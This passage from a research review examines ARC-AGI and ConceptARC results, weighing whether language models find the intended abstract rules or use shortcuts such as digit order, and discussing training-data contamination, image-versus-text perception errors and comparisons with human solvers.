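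Numerical shortcuts probably can't account for the whole drop. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2's score fell by about 18% of its original value. In ConceptARC, o3 gave unintended rules for 21% of its correct grids, and only some of those rules used the digits as numbers. A model that loses a shortcut can sometimes find the intended rule instead. The comparison is rough because the models and puzzles differ.

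### Evidence that models have trained on ARC data

Overfitting requires exposure to ARC data, and good evidence shows that several models had it. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 version tested in December 2024 on 75% of the public training set. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the foundation had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the data had helped.

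Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on even more of the corpus. The company first reported in the model's *System Card* (2025) that it had used only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, then corrected the card to say that it had also used the public test set. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for ARC-AGI-2, and the scores in the corrected card come from tasks outside the training data. Beger and colleagues note in *PotARCin* that Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly also trained on ARC-AGI-1 data and that other leading models probably had similar exposure.

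When ARC Prize checked the scores of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, only grids of integers. The model's reasoning still included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which match the integers to the correct colours in ARC's code. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, take this as a strong sign that ARC data is well represented in the model.

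Chollet and colleagues believe that models are now overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "accidentally or intentionally", even though the official test tasks are secret. They argue that a reasoning model can adapt what it has learned to somewhat different problems. If the public and hidden tasks are too similar, extensive training on the public ones will raise the score on the hidden ones, even if the model hasn't memorised any answers. They could not measure the size of this effect.

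Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches to the benchmark in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, and similarly could not determine whether larger models scored higher because of better reasoning or because of contamination and optimisation for the benchmark. They proposed comparing scores across versions as a check, and found that all types of system did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. The best models of late 2026 have almost closed that gap, but this doesn't settle the question, because ARC-AGI-2's public tasks have been available for training since early 2025.

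None of this shows that exposure to ARC causes models to use unintended rules. Knowing the colour code could even have the opposite effect, because a model that interprets 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the designers intended, may be less likely to compare the digits by size.

The o3 results also weaken the connection. The ConceptARC study tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released publicly in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that this version, unlike the December one, was not directly trained on ARC, although some indirect exposure is likely. The public version still stated rules about the largest colour. A model may not need much ARC training to find such patterns, since anyone who receives a puzzle's colours as numbers might try comparing them.

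### Overfitting or awkward symbols

GPT-5.2's scores may have dropped simply because grids of punctuation marks are harder for a language model to process. Training data contains many tables and matrices of digits but few of ampersands and percent signs. Many of these symbols also have special meanings in code and formatted text. A model could understand both versions of a puzzle equally well but make more copying mistakes in the one with symbols.

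The choice of characters can affect a model's answers on simple tasks. In one test in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), a small Llama model counted ten repetitions of the same item. It answered correctly when the item was the digit 0 or 1, but answered 8 when the item was "apple", "cat" or the letter X. The model has only about a billion parameters, so it may be a poor guide to GPT-5.2, but its errors on this task have nothing to do with overfitting to ARC.

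Language models don't depend entirely on the digits. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) found that models could still solve a non-trivial number of ARC problems when arbitrary tokens from their vocabulary replaced the usual ones. GPT-5.2 also solved more than 60% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks when symbols replaced the digits. Both explanations are compatible with these results because they concern only the drop in score.

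Symbols may also hide that the puzzle comes from ARC. A model that recognises the format can use what it knows about these puzzles, such as that the values are colours, that 0 is usually the background, and that the rules tend to involve objects and symmetry. Not using this knowledge would lower the score even if the model had never used a numerical shortcut. The model would still have been depending on the benchmark, but in a different way from ranking colours by their digits.

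One control would be to keep the digits but change which colour each one stands for. For example, every 2 could become a 7 and every 7 a 4 in both the demonstrations and the test grid, with 0 kept as the background. The input would then contain only familiar characters. If the model's score fell as much as it does with symbols, unusual characters could not be the cause, and the model would have to depend on the original code or on memories of particular puzzles. If the score stayed the same, the difficulty of the symbols would become a more likely explanation.

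The researchers would need to average over many such reassignments, because a single one could have odd effects. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), a model that had to learn invented words for colours and operations did better or worse depending on which word stood for which colour.

An unchanged score would not show whether the model uses numerical shortcuts. Reassigned digits still have an order, so some accidental patterns would vanish and others would appear, and a model that uses such shortcuts might score about the same on average. The researchers would also have to read the rules, or check whether the model's answer changes when only the order of the colours changes.

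Second, the model may have trained on recoloured puzzles. Developers of ARC systems often swap colours to create more training examples, as *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (2026) does. A model trained this way could handle any assignment of digits to colours and still be overfitted to grids of digits.

Comparing digits and symbols on a newly invented type of grid problem, unlike anything in ARC, would help test the second possibility. A similar drop in score there would suggest that symbols are harder to process, while a much smaller drop would support overfitting to ARC. Beger and colleagues ran neither control, so their experiment shows that GPT-5.2's score depends on the encoding but not why.

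## Intended rules followed by wrong grids

When models get the puzzles as images, output-grid accuracy understates how often they find the intended rule. The table shows both measures for the three models that Beger and colleagues tested at medium effort with Python. The last two rows are counts out of 480 test grids.

| Visual setting | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-intended rule | 40.0% | 14.4% | 23.5% |
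| Correct grid | 29.2% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| Difference in points | 10.8 | 7.5 | 17.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 6.2 to 15.5 | 4.3 to 10.7 | 14.0 to 21.4 |
| Intended rule but wrong grid | 94 | 50 | 91 |
| Correct grid but no intended rule | 42 | 14 | 6 |

About half of o3's intended rules came with a wrong grid, as did 72% of Claude's and 81% of Gemini's. If both kinds of mismatch were equally common, the probability of such a lopsided split would be below 1 in 100,000 for each model, according to McNemar's test. The confidence intervals are probably slightly too narrow, because they treat the 480 test grids as independent even though each puzzle's three test grids share the same demonstrations.

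Images also made the intended rules harder to find. With images, o3 found 70% as many intended rules as it did from text, Gemini about half as many and Claude only a quarter as many. Accuracy fell by a similar amount for all three models, between 46 and 55 points, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal that o3 kept much more of its ability to find the intended rules than Claude did.

### Misread grids

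The team also looked for visual errors, where a wrong grid, or a mismatch between the grid and the rule, seemed to come at least partly from misreading the image. Among all the answers they could judge, including correct ones, they found visual errors in 49.1% of o3's, 59.7% of Claude's and 77.3% of Gemini's.

The models often got the size of the grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place or gave a colour the wrong number. People never had to convert colours to numbers, and mistakes in doing so have little to do with abstraction. A model can correctly identify a cell as cyan and still give a number other than 8, ARC's code for cyan.

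The output grid agreed with the stated rule in over 90% of cases, so a model may often have applied its rule correctly to a grid it had misread.

Python helped o3 much more with images than with text. The table converts the team's percentages for o3's four visual settings back into counts.

| o3 with images | Correct grids | Intended rules | Intended rules with a correct grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 32 | 152 | 26 |
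| Medium effort | 27 | 146 | 15 |
| Low effort, Python | 87 | 181 | 69 |
| Medium effort, Python | 140 | 192 | 98 |

At medium reasoning effort, o3 produced 46 more intended rules and 113 more correct grids with Python than without it. It turned about half of its intended rules into correct grids with Python, but only about a tenth without it. Increasing the reasoning effort without Python made no clear difference.

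Beger and colleagues attribute the improvement to image-processing libraries. A program can measure the picture, find the lines between cells and look up each cell's colour, while a model without such tools has to estimate these. Python can also compute the output grid, but that was probably not the main benefit, because Python barely changed o3's accuracy when the puzzles were given as text. Python helped more at medium effort than at low effort, possibly because o3 mostly used its extra reasoning to run more code.

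### Four steps that can fail

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, divide solving into four steps:

1. See the demonstrations correctly.
2. Infer the rule.
3. See the test grid correctly.
4. Apply the rule to it.

A model that gives the intended rule but the wrong grid has probably failed at the third or fourth step. In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom shapes, for example, a model might miss the lowest shape in the test grid and remove the one above it. Another might identify every shape but drop a row while copying the rest of the grid. Both would give the same rule, and a reader couldn't always tell from their grids which step had failed.

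Wang and colleagues classify the first and third steps as perception and the other two as reasoning. They argue that models do badly on ARC-like puzzles mainly because of errors in perception, and that researchers have mistaken these for errors in reasoning.

To test the idea, the researchers split the work into two stages. First, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) describes each image in words. It gets only one image at a time, so it can't compare an input with its output and reveal the rule in its description. Then a model receives all the images with their descriptions and solves the puzzle. The researchers compared this with the usual method, in which the model solves the puzzle from the images in one stage.

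They used three datasets. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and simpler rules than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver works out what one set of drawings has in common that another set lacks, then sorts new drawings. In ACRE, the solver sees which combinations of objects activate a device and predicts what other combinations will do.

| Dataset | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
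| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, the researchers also gave LLaVA-1.5, a fairly weak model, descriptions written by GPT-4o. Its success rate rose to 82.5%, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o achieved by itself. Most of the difference between the two models on this dataset therefore came from how well they recognized the objects. The result may not carry over to grid puzzles, because a handful of distinct objects is easier to describe in words than a grid full of cells. On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o still failed four puzzles in five with its own descriptions.

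### The 80% figure

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on samples of 50 puzzles from Mini-ARC, 50 from ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong and report that about 80% came from perception. The table shows their combined counts for the three datasets.

| Earliest step that failed | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
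| See the demonstrations | 92 | 54 |
| Infer the rule | 15 | 28 |
| See the test input | 11 | 8 |
| Apply the rule | 2 | 6 |
| All failures | 120 | 96 |

Perception failures account for 86% of all failures with images only and 65% with descriptions. The descriptions reduced perception failures by 41, but the models solved only 24 more puzzles because reasoning failures doubled from 17 to 34.

This probably happened because a model can fail at more than one step, and the method counts only the earliest failure. Suppose a model misreads 80 puzzles out of 100, and would infer the wrong rule for half of all puzzles even if it read them correctly. It fails the 80 puzzles it misreads and half of the other 20, for a total of 90. The method attributes 80 of those 90 failures, or 89%, to perception, but the model would still fail 50 puzzles with perfect perception. The researchers acknowledge that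 errors carry over from one step to the next, but their percentages don't measure how many more puzzles a model would solve with better perception.

The method also undercounts the pattern seen in the ConceptARC results. A model might misread one cell in a demonstration, still state the intended rule, and then draw the wrong grid. Wang and colleagues would assign this failure to the first step, while Beger and colleagues would count the rule as intended. This may partly explain why only 2 of the 44 Mini-ARC failures with images alone fell under the third or fourth step, whereas 28% of o3's wrong grids on ConceptARC came with an intended rule. The two studies also used different models.

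It is also hard to separate perception from abstraction. The description prompts told the model to attend to features that people notice naturally, such as objects and their colours and shapes. But ARC's designers wanted to test, among other things, whether a solver sees a grid as a set of objects. If a model needs a prompt to do this, its failure without one could count as either poor perception or a weak prior for objectness.

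Separating description from reasoning could also explain the gains, because it changes how the model works as well as what it sees. *Compose and Fuse*, a study of models that combine several kinds of input, found that a similar prompt to recognise first and then reason restored performance. It concluded that the models could do both tasks but had trouble doing them in one pass, and that the main barrier was integration rather than perception. Wang and colleagues attribute their gains solely to better perception, but their comparison doesn't rule out an effect from separating the two steps.

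### Images for the rule and text for the grid

If images mostly interfere with the later steps, a model might do better using images to find the rule and text to apply it. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) tried this on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

In the first comparison, each model stated a rule after seeing the demonstrations either as text or as images, then applied it to the test grid in text, so only the format used to find the rule differed. In the second, the model applied the rules found from images, with the grids shown either as text or as images.

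| Correct grids (%) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule from text, applied in text | 10.5 | 35.25 | 42.5 |
| Rule from images, applied in text | 13.5 | 38.75 | 45.5 |
| Rule from images, applied in images | 6.25 | 23.75 | 25.0 |

Finding the rule from images raised accuracy by 3 to 3.5 points, but applying it in images lowered accuracy by 7 to 21 points. The loss is large enough to be convincing. The gain is only 12 to 14 tasks per model in what seems to be a single run, though all three models improved.

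In one example, GPT-4o read the grids as text and proposed to "select the number with the highest count". When it saw them as images, it proposed the right rule, which was to keep the large connected blocks of colour. The rule it proposed from text resembles the frequency shortcuts that models used on ConceptARC. But Zhang and colleagues measured only whether the final grids were correct, so it isn't clear how often images led to an intended rule instead of an unintended one.

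This result seems to conflict with the ConceptARC study, where models found fewer intended rules from images than from text. One likely reason is that the models in this experiment also got the demonstrations as text when they applied the rule, so unlike the models in the ConceptARC study, they could correct a rule based on a misread image. The benefit may therefore come from having both formats.

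*How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning* (Wen, Wang and Bilal, 2025) supports this explanation. It compared nine ways of presenting ARC grids as text or images, and found that structured text gave precise coordinates while images preserved two-dimensional shapes. Combining the two helped models carry out instructions more reliably. Performance with images also depended on resolution. Vision models usually cut a picture into patches of fixed size, and if the patches don't line up with the cells, one patch can contain parts of several cells. This could explain why models miscount rows and columns.

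Zhang and colleagues also used images to check answers. The model applied the rule in text, then checked a picture of its output against the pattern in the demonstrations. If the output didn't match, the model tried again. Using images both to find the rule and to check the answer raised o4-mini's accuracy from 42.25% to 46.75% and Gemini's from 35% to 42.25%. When o4-mini checked its answers in text instead, three rounds of correction raised its accuracy by only one percentage point.

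Text can cause perception problems too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) tested nine ways of presenting the opening screens of two ARC-AGI-3 games. The original text format used 3,500 tokens per screen, but with it the model scored only 3 of 28 points for understanding what was there. For example, it mistook a gauge of its remaining moves for decoration. The study concludes that models run out of moves mainly because they misunderstand the screen rather than because they plan badly, but the format test covered only two screens.

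### Wrong grids from text

Claude often stated the intended rule but gave a wrong grid, even when it received the digits directly. In the textual setting with Python, 64 of its 216 wrong grids (30%) came with the intended rule, compared with 11 of 117 for o3 and 11 of 190 for Gemini.

The scoring rejected some of Claude's grids only because of their format, such as brackets around the rows or commas or slashes between them. When Beger and colleagues accepted such answers, about 20 more of Claude's grids with Python counted as correct. Format can therefore explain at most about 20 of the 64 cases, and the rest had wrong contents.

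Accepting other formats had a larger effect without Python, where it raised Claude's accuracy from 60.2% to 72.5%. Gemini stayed at 66.0% and o3 at 77.1%. The researchers say that accepting other formats has little effect on their overall results. That is true for most settings, but here it moves Claude from below Gemini to above it, and about level with the human participants, who scored 73%. A program that needs one exact layout can reasonably reject the others, but putting commas between rows doesn't show whether a model understands "inside" or "middle".

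In the visual setting, the scoring also rejected a few answers that described the grid in words. The prompt may have encouraged these answers by allowing models to describe the grid "through natural language", using colour numbers.

Large output grids may also cause errors. In the "clean up" puzzles, the solver has to reproduce everything except the stray cells. When given these puzzles as text, o3 got only 47% of the grids right, while people got 89%. In the "count" puzzles, the answer is often a single short row or column, and o3 scored 80% against 61% for people. Beger and colleagues see this as a strong sign that models have trouble producing complex grids.

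Even a very low error rate matters when every cell has to be right. If a model gets each cell right 99.5% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete a three-cell row correctly 98.5% of the time but a 20-by-20 grid only 13% of the time. People had an easier job because they could copy the input grid with a button in their editor and then change a few cells, while the models had to supply every cell.

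But the size of the grid isn't the only difference between these puzzles. "Clean up" also had one of the highest shares of unintended rules, so many of the wrong grids may have come from a poor rule. And it was the models' hardest concept with text but among their easier ones with images, even though they had to write out the same large grids in both cases. A fairer test would keep the rule and the input the same and vary only how much of the output the model has to write.

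### Finding a rule and applying it

Before ARC-style reasoning models existed, researchers had noticed that language models can state a good rule and then apply it badly. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose up to five rules at a time for a set of examples. A program checked the rules against the examples, and GPT-4 revised the best one, for up to three rounds. The researchers then had both the program and GPT-4 apply the final rule to new cases and compared the results.

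The gap was widest on MiniSCAN, where the solver translates made-up words into sequences of colours. When the program applied GPT-4's rules, it got all ten new translations right for 85% of the puzzles. When GPT-4 applied the same rules, it almost never did. This is a strict measure, since a model that gets each translation right 70% of the time would get all ten right only 3% of the time. But in the one comparison with Claude 2, accuracy on single translations also fell sharply, from 41% when the program applied the rules to 4% when Claude 2 did. Claude 2's accuracy fell much less on rules about lists of numbers, from 43% to 36%, and on ACRE, from 79% to 76%.

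GPT-4 was worse at proposing rules for grids. On Mini-ARC, its rules gave the correct output for only 19% of new grids, even when a program applied them. It got 33% right when it gave the output without stating a rule. GPT-4 also depended on the program to pick out its good rules. When it had to check its own answers on MiniSCAN, it didn't solve any puzzle completely.

Newer work on arithmetic suggests the opposite. In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of simple sums, for example by reversing the digits of every number or giving the result in another base. They either gave models the new rule in words or had them infer it from up to 512 examples.

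| Accuracy | Rule in words, no examples | 512 examples, no rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 87.7% |

Most models were much better at applying the rule than at inferring it, but GPT-5, the strongest model tested, did slightly better with examples alone.

O'Brien and colleagues also had another model turn the explanations behind wrong answers into code. With 512 examples, no more than 4% of any model's wrong answers came with the right rule, compared with 30% of Claude's wrong grids on ConceptARC. Answer length may partly explain the difference, since a sum is a single number and a grid can have hundreds of cells.

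The two studies are compatible, because some rules are harder to find and others are harder to apply. When Qwen2.5 72B had 512 examples, telling it to reverse the digits, a rule that is hard to guess but easy to follow, raised its accuracy from 25% to 85%. Telling it which base to use raised its accuracy only from 36% to 44%, because converting a number takes several steps, such as the repeated division that turns 133 into 205 in base 8. MiniSCAN's rules are also laborious to apply, because one rule often has to act on the result of another. "Clean up" is similar, since its rule fits in a sentence but applying it may mean writing hundreds of cells.

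The same weakness appears in longer tasks. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt gave the procedure: assume they are, read left to right, and change the answer at the first counterexample. The procedure helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences got longer. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY*, both models compared were better at naming the right item than at acting on the rule over several turns, at least for rules about the attributes of things. Models also sometimes give grids that contradict programs they wrote for the same puzzle, as a later section describes.

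None of these studies gave models the designer's own rule for an ARC puzzle and then scored their grids. Doing so would separate finding the rule from producing the grid more cleanly than comparing stated rules with grids does. Every model would start from the same correct rule, so any wrong grid would have to come from an error in reading the test grid, applying the rule or writing out the answer.

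## Models and people compared when rules count as well as grids

As a measure of how often a solver finds the intended rule, accuracy is too high when correct grids come without that rule and too low when wrong grids come with it. If each quantity is a share of all test grids, then

intended-rule rate = accuracy − correct grids without the intended rule + wrong grids with it.

Accuracy matches the intended-rule rate only if the last two terms happen to be equal.

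The table applies this sum to models at medium effort with Python and gives the results as percentages of the 480 test grids. The results are based on percentages that Beger and colleagues published, which were first converted to whole numbers of grids. Rules that the team could not classify count as not intended.

| | Accuracy | Correct grids without the intended rule | Wrong grids with it | Intended-rule rate |
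|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 20.6 | 2.3 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 16.7 | 2.3 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 57.5 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.6 | 40.0 |

When puzzles are given as text, o3 is about 20 percentage points more accurate than Claude, but the two models state the intended rule equally often. About half of the accuracy gap comes from o3 more often producing a correct grid without stating the intended rule, and the other half comes from Claude more often stating the intended rule but producing a wrong grid. Some of Claude's grids were wrong only in their format, so more lenient scoring would narrow the accuracy gap slightly but leave the intended-rule rates unchanged.

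Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can substantially overestimate competence when models get the puzzles as text. This fits the results for o3 and Gemini, whose accuracy is 18 and 14 points above their intended-rule rates, but not for Claude, whose accuracy is slightly below its rate. So no single correction would convert every model's accuracy into an estimate of how often it finds the intended rule.

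The repeated runs on 48 test grids, without Python, support the result for o3 and Claude, whose accuracies were 13 points apart but whose intended-rule rates were within a point of each other. Gemini's rate is less certain, and the evidence is too weak to rank it clearly below the other two. In the repeated runs its rate was 56.1%, with a confidence interval of 51.5% to 60.6%, which excludes the 46.0% in the table. The 48 grids may be slightly easier, since o3's rate without Python was about five points higher on them than on the full set. Python may also have hurt Gemini, whose accuracy on the full set was higher without it.

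The intended-rule rate gives full credit for a correct rule even when the solver fails to apply it. That suits a measure of understanding, but many uses also require a correct result. If a test grid counts only when both the rule and the grid are right, o3 scores 55.0% from text, Claude 44.2% and Gemini 43.8%. On this stricter measure, o3 regains about half of its lead over Claude.

### The gaps in the human data

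People's accuracy of 73% can't be corrected in the same way, because Moskvichev and colleagues asked for a rule only after someone drew a correct grid. Nobody knows how many people had the intended rule in mind but drew the wrong grid.

The team classed 74.0% of the explanations for correct grids as intended, which is 54.0% of all first attempts. That share of first attempts would be 94.7% if every unclassifiable explanation and every wrong grid also reflected the intended rule. Because this range is so wide, a useful comparison has to leave out the wrong grids.

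The next table shows how much the result for correct grids depends on the 18.8% of human explanations that the team could not classify.

| | Share of correct grids without an intended rule |
|---|---|
| People, if all unclassifiable explanations were intended | 7.3% |
| People, leaving out the unclassifiable explanations | 8.9% |
| People, if no unclassifiable explanation was intended | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 19.7% |
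| o3, text | 27.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 27.6% |

(The rule counts that Beger and colleagues give for their word analysis imply 9.9% instead of 8.9%, a discrepancy too small to matter here.)

Beger and colleagues report a figure of about 7% for people, which is the lowest possible value because they count every unclassifiable explanation as acceptable. If all of those explanations were unacceptable, people would be almost level with o3 and Gemini and worse than Claude.

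The worst case is unlikely. For people to do as badly as Claude, about two thirds of the unclassifiable explanations would have to come from people with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 9% of the explanations that the team could classify. Somebody with a vague idea of the rule may well write a vague explanation, so the share among unclassifiable explanations is probably higher than 9%. If it were three times as high, people would lack the intended rule for about 12% of their correct grids, still less than half of o3's share. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that people lack the intended rule less often than o3 and Gemini do, and somewhat less safe to conclude the same for Claude, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

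People's lead over o3 looks less secure on the stricter measure, which requires both a correct grid and the intended rule. People score between 54.0% and 67.7%, depending on how the unclassifiable explanations are counted, and o3 scores 55.0%. Leaving those explanations out gives people about 66.5%, so they probably did better than o3, but by roughly ten points, which is less than the gap between 7% and 27% suggests.

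The human share also gives more weight to puzzles that people found easy. Each model contributes one answer per test grid, while humans contribute up to one rule for each person who solved the grid. If people miss the intended rule more often on hard puzzles, as seems likely, averaging over test grids instead of explanations would make people look somewhat worse.

### What people may have been thinking when they got the grid wrong

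Moskvichev and colleagues examined a sample of the incorrect grids that people produced. Many had careless slips, such as an extra row, and some people had clearly given up and submitted a blank grid or a copy of the input. Others were "near misses". In one "copy" puzzle, a participant correctly copied an object into a blue rectangle but deleted the original. In a puzzle about extending a line to the boundary, another participant drew the line correctly but also turned the object it started from into a solid rectangle.

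These people seem to have understood the concept, which suggests that people found the intended rule more often than their correct grids alone indicate. But the researchers don't report how many near misses there were. A participant could also grasp "copy" and still have the wrong rule, for example if they thought the object was supposed to move.

Evidence from harder puzzles points more towards wrong rules. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 of the original ARC tasks to 260 people, in a study they call CogARC. They recorded every edit but didn't ask people for their rules. In the larger of their two experiments, with 220 people, they looked for identical wrong grids that at least five people had submitted on their first attempt.

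Such shared errors were common on some tasks. In a task about completing a rotating pattern, 54 people gave the right answer first and 71 gave one of three shared wrong answers. In another, where the solver must recolour groups of fewer than three connected cells, people who made the common mistakes mostly reached their answer in few edits, as did those who got it right. One would expect this from people applying a definite but mistaken rule, whereas random slips would rarely produce the same wrong grid five times.

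Difficulty in CogARC also rose with the complexity of the rule (a correlation of 0.61), but was not clearly related to the size of the test grid (0.05) or the number of edits required (0.12). People therefore seem to have found it harder to work out the rule on these tasks than to draw the output.

In 2026 work on programs that reproduce wrong grids, LeGris and colleagues found signs that people often infer a simpler rule than the intended one. One of their tasks asks for the contents of a frame, turned or mirrored in whichever of eight ways matches scattered coloured cells outside it. A simpler rule would return the contents without turning them. The method is biased towards this finding because its edits can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so the researchers compared these programs with ones they had produced the same way from correct grids.

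Simplifying a rule is a different mistake from those common in models' unintended rules, such as ranking colours by their digits. But a simpler rule may still be unintended, and it may not even fit the demonstrations. If people's errors on ConceptARC resemble those on ARC, the missing explanations would include a fair number of incorrect rules.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) provides a better dataset for this question, with solutions and written descriptions from more than 1,700 people, covering all 800 public ARC tasks. According to the 2024 preprint, participants described their solution right after their first attempt, before they learned whether it was correct. If it was wrong, they wrote another description later. The data therefore include rules for wrong grids, written by people who, like the models, had no feedback.

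No published study seems to have sorted these descriptions into intended, unintended and incorrect rules, and many of the descriptions that accompany wrong grids may be of little use. Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and flexible*, used the same procedure with 95 people and 40 ARC tasks. Participants who failed a task generally wrote something like "I have no idea", so the researchers excluded those descriptions from the analysis.

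### Words for objects and words for cells

Beger and colleagues also compared the words used in the rules, which doesn't require anyone to decide what a rule means. They listed object words, such as "object", "shape", "line", "square" and "rectangle", and grid words, such as "cell", "pixel", "row", "value", "number" and "index", then counted the rules that contained at least one word from each list. They included only rules for correct grids and, for models, only those from the textual setting.

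People's rules were much more likely than models' rules to contain an object word and much less likely to contain a grid word. Longer rules have more chances to include a word from either list, so length alone can't explain both differences.

Word choice can affect whether a rule is classed as being about objects or about the grid. People often say "square" when they mean a single cell. "Turn the top three squares blue" would count as a rule about objects, and "set the top three cells to value 1" as a rule about the grid, though the two are the same rule. The effect could be large. In the descriptions that Johnson and colleagues analysed, "squares" and "square" were by far the most frequent words in the object category, with 609 uses between them, ahead of "blocks" with 124. Models that receive digits can also be expected to write "value" or "number" where a person would write "colour". Since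 the team has published its data, anyone could repeat the count without these words.

One part of the analysis is less open to this objection because it compares each group's unintended rules with its own intended ones. Models used object words noticeably less often in their unintended rules, while people used them about as often in both. A general habit of writing "cell" instead of "square" wouldn't produce this drop. This suggests that people who miss the intended rule still tend to think about objects, whereas models rely on something else. The comparison covers only 122 unintended rules from people and 158 from models, and the researchers call the whole word analysis preliminary.

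They also listed relevant words for each of the 16 concepts, such as "middle" and "halfway" for "center". People used these words more often than models for 13 of the concepts, sometimes by a small margin. The lists vary in quality. The one for "inside and outside" contains "in", and the one for "top and bottom" in two dimensions contains "on", words that can occur in a rule about almost anything.

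Studies of the original ARC tasks also found that people describe the puzzles in terms of objects. *Core knowledge objects in reasoning and language use* analysed explanations that people wrote so that others could solve a task without seeing the demonstrations. The explanations relied on the ideas that the parts of an object stay together and that objects affect one another by contact. Beger and colleagues report that the *H-ARC* researchers trained a simple classifier to guess a description's task from its words, and found that people used the expected core concepts of objects, geometry and number.

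People who solved the same task also tended to describe it with the same words. Johnson and colleagues divided the number of different words in a task's descriptions by the total number of words, so a lower ratio means more repetition. The ratio averaged 0.41, compared with 0.68 when they shuffled descriptions between tasks. Some of the shared vocabulary went well beyond Chollet's list of core knowledge. A few participants called a cell next to a box its "tail", and others mentioned Tetris, vessels and flowers.

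These findings support the view that the designers' concepts come naturally to people. They are weaker evidence about models, because none of these studies applied the same analysis to rules that models wrote for the same tasks.

### Groups of people and single models

At least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 test grids (99.2%). Beger and colleagues calculated a comparable percentage for models, counting a test grid if the model stated the intended rule in any of its answers.

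| Test grids with an intended rule in at least one answer | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 412 (85.8%) | 281 (58.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 346 (72.1%) | 83 (17.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 326 (67.9%) | 140 (29.2%) |
| Any of the three models | 454 (94.6%) | 320 (66.7%) |

The human figure describes a group, so it cannot be compared with a single model's. Typically 8 to 14 people worked on each test grid, and it was enough for one of them to find the rule. *H-ARC* found a large gap between individual and group accuracy on the harder half of the public ARC tasks. People succeeded on their first attempt 47.8% of the time on average, but with about ten people per task, at least one person did so on 95.8% of the tasks.

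The models' figures also come from several tries, but the number of tries differs between models. The figures for o3 cover four textual settings. Claude's and Gemini's textual totals are too high to come only from one run on the full set and the repeated runs on 48 test grids, so they must include other runs that Beger and colleagues don't describe. The differences in coverage between models may therefore partly reflect how many answers the team labelled.

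Extra attempts also help one model less than they help a group of people, because o3 tends to miss the intended rule on the same puzzles. If its misses in the four textual settings had been independent, it would have found the intended rule in at least one setting for about 95% of the test grids instead of 86%. Different people probably miss different puzzles, so a group could find rules that one model misses repeatedly.

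It is fairer to compare the group of people with the group of models. The three models together missed the intended rule on 26 test grids in the textual setting, and people missed it on four. The two groups had a roughly similar number of chances, with about five classified human rules per test grid on average and at least six answers from the models. The count was also stricter for people, because a model could get credit for an intended rule even when its grid was wrong, and a person could not. This is reasonable evidence that a group of people finds the intended rules more reliably than a group of 2025 models, though three similarly trained models are less varied than a few hundred people.

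Comparing one person with one model would require each participant's results across many puzzles. Beger and colleagues didn't have such data, and most participants saw only 17 puzzles. The closest substitute is the stricter measure above, which amounts to picking one person at random for each attempt.

### Pictures for people and digits for models

People saw coloured images, while the models with the best scores read digits. People could therefore hardly have found some of the unintended rules, such as one that treats red as "larger" than blue because its digit is higher. Shapes are also easier to see in a picture than in rows of digits. Part of the difference in rules may come from the format rather than the solver.

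Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they got the puzzles as text, and that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had taken high scores on this encoding as evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that the rules show the scores don't establish this. That reply holds for benchmark scores, but it doesn't support the broader claim that models are by nature less inclined than people to use the intended abstractions. Supporting that claim would require giving both the puzzles in the same format.

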